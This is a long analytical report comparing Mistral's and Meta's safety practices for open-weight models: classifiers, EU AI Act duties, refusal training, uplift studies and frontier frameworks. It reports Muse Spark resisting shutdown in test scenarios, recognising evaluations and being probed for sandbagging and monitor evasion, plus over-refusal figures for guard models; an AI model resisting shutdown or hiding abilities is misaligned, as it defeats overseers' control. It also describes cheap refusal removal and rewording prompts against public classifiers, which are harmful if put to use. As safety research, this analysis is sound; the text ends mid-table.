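If the score for "yes" is 2 higher than the score for "no", p, the estimated probability that an item breaks the rule, is about 0.88. A service for teenagers might block anything above 0.3, while a forum for security researchers might block only items above 0.9. The thresholds are meaningful only if the probabilities are well calibrated, as Mistral says they are, meaning that about 88 per cent of items with a p of 0.88 break the rule.

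The difficult part was teaching a small model to follow a policy it had never seen. Mistral wrote sets of easily confused policies and had a language model rewrite harmless text into pairs, with one version that breaks a given policy and one that does not. SiliconANGLE gives the example of a policy against malware instructions and a policy on discussing cybersecurity. A classifier trained on such pairs has to use the wording of the policy, because the subject of the text is not enough to tell whether it breaks the policy.

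A language model cannot generate unsafe image examples as easily as text ones, so Mistral added ordinary pictures as safe examples and used another model to filter out badly matched questions. It then merged three versions of Shieldstral: one trained on public safety data, one trained on the generated pairs, and the original general-purpose model, which was better at following instructions.

Mistral reports that Shieldstral matches or beats open guard models up to seven times its size, or roughly 21 billion parameters, on text safety, images, refusal detection and adapting to new policies. The company says it kept the test samples out of the training data. Mistral's own results compare Shieldstral only with other open guard models, and they do not measure how often an attacker who knows about the classifier could get past it.

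A company that runs a customer chatbot on Large 4 could put Shieldstral in front of it at little extra cost, since the classifier fits on one graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory and the main model needs about eight much larger ones. The company would still have to write a sensible policy, choose a threshold and decide what happens when a score exceeds it. Someone who downloads Large 4 to write malware would leave Shieldstral out. Shieldstral's weights are public too, so an attacker targeting a company that uses it could test a prompt on a private copy and reword it until the score fell below the likely threshold.

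### What EU law asks of Mistral

Mistral is based in Paris, and the EU AI Act applies to it directly. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties but not the last two. Publishing a data summary is a change for Mistral, which has declined to discuss its datasets.

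The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, and a provider whose model exceeds it can argue that the model should not be classified that way.

Providers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted for the Commission. Mistral signed it in 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the copyright chapter covers every general-purpose model, the transparency chapter exempts open-source models without systemic risk, and the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing therefore did not commit Mistral to evaluating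 every model it publishes for dangerous capabilities.

The safety chapter would require systemic risk assessment, safety frameworks, security mitigations and incident reporting, according to Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Under Measure 4.2, as described in the institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a company decides whether to develop, release or use a model based on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. Measure 8.1 has the company assign responsibility for those risks at every level of the organisation. Measure 5.1, described in the institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), calls for suitable mitigations throughout the model's life. The two indicator documents compare these measures with the policies of eight AI companies, which do not include Mistral.

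Some of these duties fit open weights awkwardly. Commitment 6 calls for cybersecurity that prevents unauthorised release of a model, which is useful only until the model is published. Mitigating risks throughout the model's life is also hard, so safety depends mostly on the decision whether to release the model.

The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), it can now demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. All three models in the table came out after the rules took effect, but only Large 4 came out after enforcement began. Since a recall could not reach copies people had already made, investigating an open-weight model before release would be far more useful.

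Licence terms also affect whether a model qualifies for the exemption. Large 3 and Small 4 qualify unless they pose systemic risk, because their Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. For Large 4, news.at reports that anyone who wants to offer it as a service to others needs a separate commercial licence from Mistral. That condition probably puts Large 4 outside what the Act counts as a free and open-source release, in which case Mistral would have to provide full documentation for it even if its training stayed below the threshold.

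### Does any Mistral model count as a systemic-risk model?

Mistral has not said publicly how it classifies Large 4, according to news.at, and the figures that would settle the question are unavailable. Stanford CRFM found that Mistral had disclosed neither the training compute nor the hardware for Medium 3. The company has published enough about its open models for a rough estimate.

One way to estimate training compute is from the hardware. Mistral trained Large 3 on 3,000 NVIDIA H200 processors, each of which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual in training. Clusters rarely sustain more than a fraction of their peak speed. At one third of peak, this one would perform about 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach the 10²⁵ threshold in nearly four months. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 newer Grace Blackwell processors, each about two and a half times as fast, which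 would take about five weeks at the same fraction of peak. Mistral could easily have crossed the threshold with Large 4, though this calculation does not show that it did.

The other approach is to estimate training compute from the model's size. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). With about 50 billion active parameters, Large 4 would reach 10²⁵ operations after training on 33 trillion tokens. Large 3 would need 41 trillion, and Small 4 about 280 trillion. In 2024, Meta reported training Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so Small 4 is almost certainly below the 10²⁵ threshold and Large 3 probably is.

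Large 4 is the uncertain case because the legal total also counts later stages of training. Three extra weeks of reinforcement learning on the whole cluster, at one third of peak speed, would have added nearly 6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than half the 10²⁵ threshold. The real addition was probably smaller, since reinforcement learning uses processors less efficiently and the same cluster was serving the preview. Even so, a pre-training run of ordinary length plus several weeks of reinforcement learning could take the total past the threshold.

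Mistral Large 24.11, the older model that MLCommons graded, may already have crossed the threshold. It has 123 billion parameters and uses all of them at every step, so it would have reached the threshold after training on about 14 trillion tokens. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

No public document establishes that any Mistral model is a systemic-risk model, but Large 4 is a strong enough candidate that the Commission has good reason to ask whether it is one. If it is, Mistral must give the regulator a safety framework and a risk assessment, and the voluntary promise it made in Seoul becomes, in substance, a legal duty.

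### The company's reasons

Mistral's main argument for lighter control is that customers should decide how they use a model. In the preview announcement it wrote that "provider-level refusals can block legitimate vulnerability research and incident response", and that losing access to a model during an attack is itself a security risk. With open weights, customers can do such work under their own policies. Mistral applies the same idea to Shieldstral, arguing that safety definitions differ between products and no single set of categories is correct.

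Tom's Hardware reports results that support the argument. On the test of reproducing and patching vulnerabilities, GPT-6 Astra scored 0 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5, which declined some of the tasks, scored 1 per cent. Defenders often need to prove that a flaw is real before anyone will fix it, so a model that refuses to help is useless to them. Mistral adds that attackers increasingly get around the safeguards of closed models.

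A model that can reproduce a vulnerability for a defender can also do it for an attacker, and after publication Mistral cannot tell which of them is using it. During the preview it could, because it gave the less restricted version only to partners it had vetted. It still does this for a specialised variant, which Orange Cyberdefense and others can use. Vetted access would meet much of the need Mistral describes without giving everyone the same capability, but it would not meet the demand for independence from a supplier, which is central to Mistral's business.

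That demand became more pressing in June 2026, when the United States temporarily restricted distribution of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to the Russian report. Mistral markets itself as the European alternative. At the launch of Large 4, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, rejected "the narrative that Europe cannot compete", ITPro reported, citing Reuters. Co-founder Guillaume Lample said that other laboratories focus less on code and cyber defence, areas where Mistral wants to lead.

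None of these arguments explains the missing framework. A company can believe that customers should set their own refusal policies and still publish the level of danger at which it would withhold a model. It can also test a model for biological weapons risks without making it refuse more cybersecurity requests.

The founders' careers make ignorance an unlikely explanation. Mensch came from Google DeepMind, where he worked on how much data large models need for their size. Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta, where both co-wrote the first LLaMA paper, published in February 2023, which included tests for toxicity and bias. However, all three left before the present system of safety frameworks existed. Anthropic published its first in September 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, when Mistral was more than a year old. The founders' earlier jobs would have taught them how to evaluate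 a model for harmful output, but not how to run a process of capability thresholds and release decisions.

They could have learned that in other ways, however, because the leading laboratories publish their methods and Mistral signed a document in Seoul that describes the process. Shieldstral and the less moderated test version of Large 4 also show that its staff can do technical safety work. Lack of money was a more plausible excuse in 2024 than it is now. In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to news.at. A framework is also among the cheapest of the six practices, and METR's list includes one from Magic, a small start-up that builds coding models.

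Mistral's safety record looks more like a choice of priorities than a lack of knowledge. The company has focused on things its customers can use, such as a configurable classifier and a model that can distinguish defensive security work from an attack. It has done much less of the work that mainly protects people who are not its customers, including published thresholds and tests for biological or chemical weapons. Mistral may have done some of that work privately, and the Commission now has the power to find out.

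## Meta's safeguards for Llama, 2023 to 2025

Meta described its safety work in much more detail than Mistral did. Between July 2023 and April 2025 it published the weights of Llama 2, 3 and 4, and for each it reported refusal training and safety tests. It released separate guard models in December 2023 and published a safety framework in February 2025. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice.

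### Refusal training for Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 as a pretrained model and a chat version trained to refuse harmful requests. *Llama 2* (2023) describes the refusal training. Annotators wrote prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, then wrote safe answers to them, and Meta trained the model on the pairs. After a few thousand examples, Meta switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compared several answers to a hostile prompt and chose the safest. Meta trained a second model to predict their choices, then trained the chat model to score well with it.

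Finally, the researchers put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before hostile prompts. The model answered more carefully with the instruction, and the researchers then trained it to give the same answers without it. They kept a new answer only if the second model rated it above the original, because the instruction sometimes made good answers vague.

More than 350 people red-teamed the Llama 2 models, including employees, contract workers and outside vendors. Meta measured progress by the number of successful attacks per tester per hour, which fell from 1.8 to 0.45 for the 7-billion-parameter model over several rounds. The testers also checked whether the models could help someone make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Meta gave no figures for these tests and reported only that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated".

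Meta's decision not to filter the pre-training data aggressively limited what this training could achieve. The company made that choice partly to avoid accidentally removing text about some demographic groups, and partly because less filtered models needed fewer examples to learn safe behaviour. Meta was discussing toxic language, and it did not describe removing weapons knowledge, the kind of filtering that lasts best after release.

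Meta published the pretrained Llama 2 models as well as the chat versions, so anyone who wanted a Llama 2 without refusals could download one. The largest pretrained model gave toxic answers to 24.6 per cent of prompts on one benchmark, compared with 0.01 per cent for the chat version. Meta told companies to add their own safeguards before using the pretrained version, but it had no way to enforce this.

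### Llama Guard

In December 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, a guard model built on the smallest Llama 2. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, sorted harmful content into six categories:

- violence and hate
- sexual content
- guns and illegal weapons, including chemical and biological agents
- regulated or controlled substances
- suicide and self-harm
- criminal planning

Each request to Llama Guard contains an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the chatbot's, the categories with a description of what each one allows and forbids, and the conversation to judge. Llama Guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the categories the text violates.

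Llama Guard checks prompts and answers separately because either one can be harmful alone. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks a harmless question about how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo.

A company can rewrite the categories without retraining the model because they are part of the request. To make Llama Guard follow the list it was given, Meta took some harmful examples, deleted the violated categories from the list and relabelled the examples as safe. Mistral's Shieldstral took a similar idea further in 2026. On a test set OpenAI built around its own moderation rules, Llama Guard scored 0.847 out of 1 when given OpenAI's categories and 0.872 when also given a few examples. OpenAI's own filter scored 0.856.

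Llama Guard's training data contained few examples of the most severe harms. Of its 13,997 labelled prompts, 166 concerned guns and illegal weapons and 89 concerned self-harm. Nearly all the data was in English. Inan and colleagues also warned that an attacker might be able to manipulate the classifier through the text it was judging.

Meta expanded the system in July 2024 with Llama Guard 3, which covers 13 hazard categories in several languages, plus the abuse of tools that run code. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that using it to check both prompts and answers in English reduced harmful answers by 86 per cent but roughly doubled the number of harmless requests refused. It reduced answers involving child sexual exploitation by 59 per cent but did not reduce answers about indiscriminate weapons. This may be only because the main model already refused almost every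 weapons prompt in the test.

A company running a customer service bot might reasonably switch off a filter that doubles mistaken refusals, or use it only for some categories, which Meta allows. The protection therefore depends on the deployer. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues at Meta (2024) wrote in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* that they expected application developers to use guard models "as a matter of best practice", and they assessed the overall risk to those developers with the filters running.

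That method suits harms to the deployer, such as a hijacked chatbot leaking customer data, because the deployer has good reason to install the filter. It works poorly for one risk that Wan and colleagues put in the same group, a model's willingness to help with cyberattacks, because the victims are third parties and the attacker chooses whether to run the filter.

### The Llama 3 uplift studies

Alongside Llama Guard, Meta released CyberSecEval, a set of automated security tests that other developers could run on their own models. The first version measured how often a model suggested insecure code and how often it agreed to help with a cyberattack. The second, in 2024, added tests of whether a model could exploit software flaws and whether hidden instructions could hijack it. Tests like these do not measure whether a model's answers would help anyone carry out an attack.

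For Llama 3, Meta ran two uplift studies, which compare how well people do a harmful task with a model and without it. The cyber study had 62 volunteers, all Meta employees, with 31 experts in offensive security and 31 people in technical jobs without that expertise. Each spent an hour on a simulated hacking challenge with internet access, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with internet access and Llama 3 405B, the largest model. Meta recorded how many phases of an attack each person completed, from scanning the network to gaining higher privileges, and how long each phase took.

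| Group | Phases completed with Llama 3 | Time per phase |
|---|---|---|
| 31 novices | 22% more | 9 min 12 s shorter |
| 31 experts | 6% fewer | 1 min 44 s shorter |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice completed either challenge. Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was marginal and inconsistent.

The study was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Wan and colleagues acknowledged that results varied so much between people that they could detect only large effects, so the 22 per cent gain for novices could be real or due to chance. Everyone also used the model second, after an hour of practice, which would make Llama look more helpful than it was. But some volunteers were short of time in the second session because of other meetings, and some hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers, which would make it look less helpful. Giving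 half the volunteers the model first could have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the model.

The chemical and biological study had a stronger design because it compared separate groups. Teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a chemical or biological attack, covering how they would acquire, produce, weaponise and deliver an agent. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience in science or operations. The control teams had only the internet, while the others also had Llama 3 with web search, software for running calculations and a library of several hundred relevant scientific papers.

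Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning then scored each plan for accuracy, detail, chance of avoiding detection and probability of success. They settled differences through a Delphi process, a structured method for combining expert judgements. Teams with Llama 3 did not score significantly higher, either overall or in separate analyses of the 70B and 405B models and of chemical and biological plans. Meta concluded that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of increasing such attacks.

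Meta reported that a preliminary study had shown the sample was large enough, but it did not publish the number of teams or their scores, so outsiders cannot tell how large an effect the main study could have missed. The main study also tested planning on paper, so it could not show whether the model would help someone who was stuck in a laboratory. Even so, Mistral has published nothing comparable for any of its models.

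Wan and colleagues also tested Llama 3 acting alone and in conversation with a target. In 85 simulated ransomware attacks, it failed every time it tried to exploit a weakness. In simulated phishing conversations, human graders gave Llama 3 405B 2.62 out of 5 for persuasion, compared with 2.90 for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and 1.53 for Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B. Llama 3 405B scored highest on one test, exploiting flaws in very small programs, where it beat GPT-4 Turbo by more than a fifth. Wan and colleagues called this incremental progress because the programs were far simpler than real software.

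For the phishing tests, Wan and colleagues used a version of Llama 3 without refusal training, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. This was a step towards adversarial fine-tuning, but Meta did not report training the model further in harmful skills. Wan and colleagues acknowledged that fine-tuning or better tools might make the model better at autonomous attacks.

### Removing the refusals

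An attacker could get a model without refusals even without access to Meta's internal version. Within months of Llama 3's first release, *Badllama 3* (2024) showed that the refusal training could be removed from the 8B model with less than 50 cents of rented computing and from the 70B model with less than $2.50. It estimated that the same job had taken hundreds of hours of processor time in 2022 and tens of hours in 2023. Others can reuse the modified model once one person has made it.

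Because refusals were so easy to remove, the relevant evidence about a determined attacker came from the uplift studies, which tested whether the model's knowledge was useful. Assessing that risk therefore depends heavily on two studies. One was too small to detect moderate effects, and the other has no published sample size.

### The Frontier AI Framework

Meta (2025) published its *Frontier AI Framework* on 3 February 2025, days before the summit that served as the deadline for the Seoul commitments. Techzine, citing TechCrunch, reported that experts saw the framework as a response to criticism of Meta's open releases. The deadline is enough to explain the timing, though Meta may have had both reasons.

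Many developers' frameworks start from a capability, such as expert knowledge of virology, and set a threshold for it. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes that it wants to prevent and works backwards to the steps an attacker would need to take. It names six outcomes:

- fully automated intrusion into a well-protected corporate network
- automated discovery and use of serious unknown software flaws before defenders can patch them
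- widespread economic damage from automated scams
- the spread of known medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people with low or moderate skills
- the spread of high-impact biological weapons to highly skilled groups
- the development of new high-impact biological weapons

For each outcome, Meta describes one or more threat scenarios, which are essential steps toward it. An outcome qualifies only if it is plausible, catastrophic, impossible to achieve in the same way with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta then assigns a model to one of three levels.

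| Level | Meta's test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned form of release | Stop development; only a few experts keep access |
| High | The model gives significant help towards a scenario but does not enable it | No outside release until mitigations reduce the risk to moderate |
| Moderate | The model gives no significant help | Release, with mitigations that depend on the test results |

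On paper this is a serious commitment. METR found in March 2025 that only seven of the twelve published frameworks, including Meta's, contained conditions for halting development. Meta's contained eight of the nine elements METR looked for, lacking only a schedule for how often to run evaluations.

The wording makes the top level hard to reach. A model "uniquely enables" a scenario only if the scenario would not happen without that particular model. Meta also compares the help a model provides with what people can already do using existing resources, including other AI models. If a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model, Meta's version adds little by this test, and Meta can release it. The rule applies the marginal risk argument, and its baseline rises each time any developer releases a stronger model.

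Meta also relies on its own judgement to assess uplift, stating that the science of evaluation cannot yet provide definitive numerical thresholds. Experts deliberate, and senior managers make the final decision. The framework's scope is unclear. Its introduction applies it to models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, while its appendix defines frontier AI as models that exceed them. Under the appendix's definition, the framework would not cover a model that only matched its closed rivals.

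Meta lists fine-tuning, misuse filters, geographic restrictions and staged release as examples of mitigations. Of these, only staged release keeps much of its value when the weights are open. Meta promises to consider the release plan and the tools an attacker might add to the model, but it does not commit to retraining the model as an attacker would.

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, commended Meta for publishing the framework but criticised it for covering only misuse and neglecting AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The second criticism is slightly overstated, because several of Meta's scenarios involve automated hacking or fraud, which are tasks for agents, though a human attacker directs the system in all of them. The framework has no threshold for a model that pursues harmful aims of its own, although Meta notes that deception could make test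 results unreliable.

Meta replaced the framework in April 2026, as it announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

### Meta's case for openness

When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, it said it was publishing the weights so that more people could examine the models and find their weaknesses, small companies could build products without paying to train a model from scratch, and expertise would spread beyond a few large firms. In the 2025 framework, Meta added that open weights let outside experts assess a model's capabilities independently, which would improve Meta's own evaluations and the wider science of risk.

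The framework also requires Meta to consider benefits when deciding how to release a model below the critical level. Meta acknowledges in it that benefits cannot be measured precisely, and gives scientific research as an example of something valuable but hard to quantify. In principle a large expected benefit could outweigh a risk, but the framework separately forbids releasing a model rated high. Benefits should therefore affect the decision only for models rated moderate, provided they do not influence the rating itself.

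Critics accept that openness helps research but dispute that it makes the models safer. *Badllama 3* is a good example of the outside scrutiny Meta wanted, because the researchers needed downloaded weights to run their tests. But once they found a weakness, Meta could not fix it in copies people already had. Outside scrutiny is also incomplete when the developer keeps its tests private. Meta compared Llama 3's refusals with those of competing systems on internal benchmarks, but it did not name the competitors and acknowledged that outsiders could not reproduce the figures.

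The disagreement largely depends on marginal risk. Meta's uplift studies gave some support to its position for Llama 3 in 2024, but each more capable model needs new evidence.

### What Meta published with Llama 4

Llama 4, released in April 2025, was the first major Llama generation after the framework. Meta published a model card with it but no research paper on the scale of Llama 3's. The card describes expert-designed evaluations for chemical and biological risks, red-teaming for child safety, and tests of whether the models could automate cyberattacks. Meta concluded that the models did not plausibly enable a catastrophic cyber outcome, but it gave no participant numbers or scores that would let outsiders check this. Although Meta had just promised a more formal process, it published less evidence for Llama 4 than for Llama 3.

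The card disclosed more about training data than Mistral's documents did. According to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, Meta used public and licensed data as well as information from its own products, including public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's conversations with its Meta AI chatbot. This disclosure covers where the data came from, but not whether Meta removed hazardous scientific material from it.

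### Refusing the EU Code of Practice

On 18 July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on LinkedIn that the company would not sign the EU's Code of Practice, which Mistral signed. He argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He also said it would slow the development and use of advanced models in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them. He cited a letter in which more than 40 large European businesses had asked the Commission to delay the rules.

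Kaplan did not specify which measures went too far. A company that objected only to the copyright chapter could still have accepted the safety and security chapter, as Elon Musk's xAI did later that month. Meta rejected both, along with the transparency chapter.

The safety chapter would have mattered more to Meta than to Mistral, because Meta had certainly built a model above the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters, all active at every step, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than three times the threshold. The Act applies to Meta whether or not it signs, and the deadline for older models like this one is 2027. If Meta does not sign, it must show by other means that it meets the same legal duties.

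The refusal does not show that Meta had stopped testing its models or abandoned its framework. Much of the Code's safety chapter overlaps with what the framework already promised, including risk assessment, thresholds and decisions not to release. The main difference is that the Code would have let the Commission judge Meta's conduct against an agreed standard, whereas Meta wrote the framework itself, decides when a model has reached a threshold and can change the text at any time.

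The framework is still stronger evidence of uptake than Mistral's signature, because it contains thresholds that outsiders can compare with Meta's later releases, and Mistral has published none. Meta's reluctance to answer to outsiders was not limited to the EU, however. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported that Meta was the only one of the five American companies that did not reply to the Future of Life Institute's survey for its December 2025 safety index.

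## Meta's Muse models and its return to open weights

In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, its first major model without public weights, and described the model's safety tests in far more detail than it had for any Llama model. By mid-October it had also published the weights of two Muse models, one small and one large. Because Meta released Muse models with and without public weights within about six months, the family gives some evidence of how much open release itself affects safety practice.

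### A closed launch under a new framework

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April as the model behind Meta AI, the assistant in its apps. Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division set up in 2025 under chief AI officer Alexandr Wang, built the model. Fortune (2026) reported that few people could use it outside Meta's own products, although Meta planned a private preview for selected partners. Wang said that Meta had "plans to open-source future versions", according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*.

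On the same day, Meta replaced its 2025 framework with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which it says applies equally to open releases, controlled access and closed products. The new framework keeps the existing risk categories of cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and adds loss of control, the risk that people can no longer reliably test, monitor or direct a model. Meta also commits to assessing models before and after it adds safeguards, and to publishing the results in a Safety & Preparedness Report.

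Meta rates a model "high" if releasing it could contribute substantially to one of the framework's threat scenarios. It can release such a model only after safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". Chief AI officer Wang and the director of alignment and risk led these decisions for Muse Spark, so Wang helped judge the risk of a model that his own division had built.

The evidence is in Meta's 158-page *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, twenty days after the launch. Meta tested three versions of the model: Muse Spark without surrounding filters, a "helpful-only" version without the training that teaches the model to refuse, and Meta AI, the complete product with its instructions, filters and other protections. Only the first two resemble what a person could get from published weights.

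### Chemical and biological tests

Meta focused on the danger that people with low or moderate skills would obtain less destructive chemical or biological weapons, and that highly skilled groups would obtain the most destructive known ones. It postponed a full assessment of whether the model could help create new biological weapons, because the model was then available only in Meta's own products. Meta acknowledged that the risk there might be similar.

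Some of the tests measured scientific knowledge and troubleshooting. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, Muse Spark scored 49.7 per cent, well above the expert baseline and level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had released a year earlier, scored 26.1 per cent.

In other tests, the model could use biological software. The helpful-only version scored 96.8 out of 100 for designing DNA fragments that could be joined into a longer sequence, and 54.1 for altering sequences to avoid the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. On five harder tasks in computational biology, Muse Spark averaged 46.2, against 58.5 for GPT-5.4 and 59.5 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta describes its model as equal to or better than its peers on four of these five tasks, which is generous, since GPT-5.4 scored higher on all five.

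The most direct evidence came from 44 tasks that Meta developed with Faculty, a British AI company. Each task represented a step at which an attacker would normally get stuck. Meta ran the helpful-only version on an isolated cluster, without internet access or other tools. Even this version sometimes refused, so the testers rewrote its instructions to override the refusals. An open-weight model that Meta calls OSS Model A then graded up to ten answers per task against a scoring guide written by specialists. Meta counted a task as "possibly enabling" if the answers earned at least 50 per cent of the points on average, and as "likely enabling" if they earned at least 70 per cent.

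| Tasks at or above "possibly enabling" | Muse Spark, helpful-only | OSS Model A |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Planning, secrecy and other operations | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |

OSS Model A graded both its own answers and Muse Spark's, which may have inflated its own scores. Meta found that experts disagreed about how to design the tasks and what score would indicate real help to an attacker, so the cut-offs of 50 and 70 per cent are partly conventions. Meta also calls the results a lower bound, because a model with internet access and uploaded documents would probably do better. Unlike the Llama 3 study, these tests had no human participants, so they cannot show whether a novice could follow the model's instructions.

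From this evidence, Meta concluded that it could not rule out Muse Spark contributing substantially to a chemical or biological attack if released without protection, so it rated the model "high" before safeguards. This was a cautious response to uncertain evidence, since Meta acted without requiring proof of danger. After adding safeguards, it rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower" and kept the model in Meta AI.

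The public evidence for the lower rating is mainly refusal tests on Meta AI, which refused 98.0 per cent of 501 hazardous biology prompts, compared with 95.4 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.2 per cent for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. When Meta put the prompts into five standard attack templates, the refusal rate stayed between 92.6 and 99.2 per cent.

These templates were fixed, whereas a persistent attacker changes tactics after each refusal. Meta plans to study such adaptive attacks on chemical and biological topics. In a separate test on general harmful requests, attackers that adapted over several turns succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time against Muse Spark without Meta AI's filters, compared with 37.6 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 31.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Monitoring to catch people who keep trying is therefore an important part of Meta's case.

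### Cyberattacks and loss of control

Meta had a different reason for rating the cyber risk "moderate or lower". Muse Spark wasn't good enough at hacking. It succeeded in 65.4 per cent of its attempts at Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, while Anthropic reported 93 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. On CyberGym, which requires a model to trigger known flaws in real open-source software, Muse Spark succeeded 43.5 per cent of the time and Opus 4.6 66.6 per cent. To check whether its testing software had held Muse Spark back, Meta ran Opus 4.6 on the same setup, where Opus did slightly better, with 72.2 per cent.

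Irregular, a security company, privately tested Muse Spark with its own software. The model solved 19 of 27 challenges that required a single skill, but none of ten scenarios in which it had to break into a network and move between machines. It usually managed the early reconnaissance and sometimes the first break-in, but failed to move further through the network. Meta acknowledges that a human attacker could still use the skills the model has.

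The cyber chapter also includes a fraud test, in which the model tried to persuade a sceptical simulated victim to do something such as click a link. Across 852 scenarios, Muse Spark scored 57.3 out of 100, slightly above Kimi K2.5's 54.0. Meta did not consider this a major advance over what was already available.

To assess the risk of loss of control, Meta examined whether the model could speed up AI development beyond people's ability to evaluate it, hide its abilities in tests or evade automated monitoring. Muse Spark scored 15.8 on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, against 52.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, although Opus may have memorized some winning solutions. Muse Spark also struggled to pursue a hidden aim while doing another task. Meta found insufficient evidence that the model deliberately underperformed on the dangerous-capability tests, and again rated the risk "moderate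 or lower".

In artificial scenarios testing for behaviour such as resisting shutdown, Muse Spark took harmful actions 47.7 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognised evaluations more often than any model it had previously tested. Results would be misleading if a model behaved well only because it suspected a test. Meta's follow-up found that awareness of being tested affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities. Meta concedes that behavioural tests alone could not expose a model sophisticated enough to make the whole evaluation look credible.

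### Which safeguards depend on Meta's servers

Meta withholds some details of its safeguards to avoid helping attackers, but it has published enough to work out how well the main ones would work if people could download Muse Spark.

| Safeguard for Muse Spark | Location | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI's instructions and filters | Meta's servers | Lost |
| Deterrence of repeated misuse and monitoring of long-term activity | Meta's servers | Lost |
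| Classifiers that look for cyber misuse | Meta's servers | Lost |
| Limits on which tools the model can use | Meta's product | Lost, because users can connect their own |
| Refusal training | Weights | Present but removable |
| Filtering of training data | Weights | Lasting, where Meta removed hazardous material |

Meta mentions data filtering in its April announcement but does not say what it removed. The scores for biology and chemistry show that a good deal of hazardous knowledge remained.

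Refusal training provides some of the protection. In Meta's cyber-misuse test, attacks succeeded 9.0 per cent of the time against Muse Spark alone and 8.2 per cent against Meta AI, so most of the resistance was already in the weights. But Meta published the main biology and chemistry refusal rates only for Meta AI, and the lower rating depends on those rates. Anyone with the weights could also train the model to stop refusing. Meta left that possibility out of its assessment, explaining that "we assume a threat model of a user without access to model weights".

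The assumption was reasonable for a closed product, but because of it, the "moderate or lower" rating for chemical and biological risk does not measure the risk of releasing the same model openly. The cyber rating would apply more easily to an open release, since Meta based it on weak capabilities and treated monitoring as an extra control, though Meta would first have to find out how much those capabilities improved with further training.

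In May, Wang said that Muse Spark was unsuitable for open release. The April assessment gave Meta a strong safety reason for that position, regardless of any commercial interest in keeping the model closed.

### Muse Glimmer

On 10 August Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, an updated version of the larger model. Meta made Glimmer by distillation, which trains a small model to reproduce the behaviour of a larger one. Compressed versions of Glimmer run on a well-equipped personal computer.

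Unsloth's *Muse-Glimmer-30B*, a repost of the model card, gives Meta's safety ratings. Meta considers Glimmer outside the Advanced AI Scaling Framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark, but assessed it "as a matter of prudence".

| Risk | Meta's rating for Glimmer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | Moderate or lower | Measured on scientific benchmarks and the bottleneck tasks |
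| Cyber | Moderate or lower | Inferred from Muse Spark's rating |
| Loss of control | Moderate or lower | Inferred from Muse Spark's rating |

Meta gives scores for the scientific benchmarks but only the overall rating for the bottleneck tasks. Its published results allow a comparison with an earlier open-weight Meta model, with Muse Spark and with Kimi K3, a much larger Chinese open-weight model.

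| Test, per cent correct | Llama 4 Maverick | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
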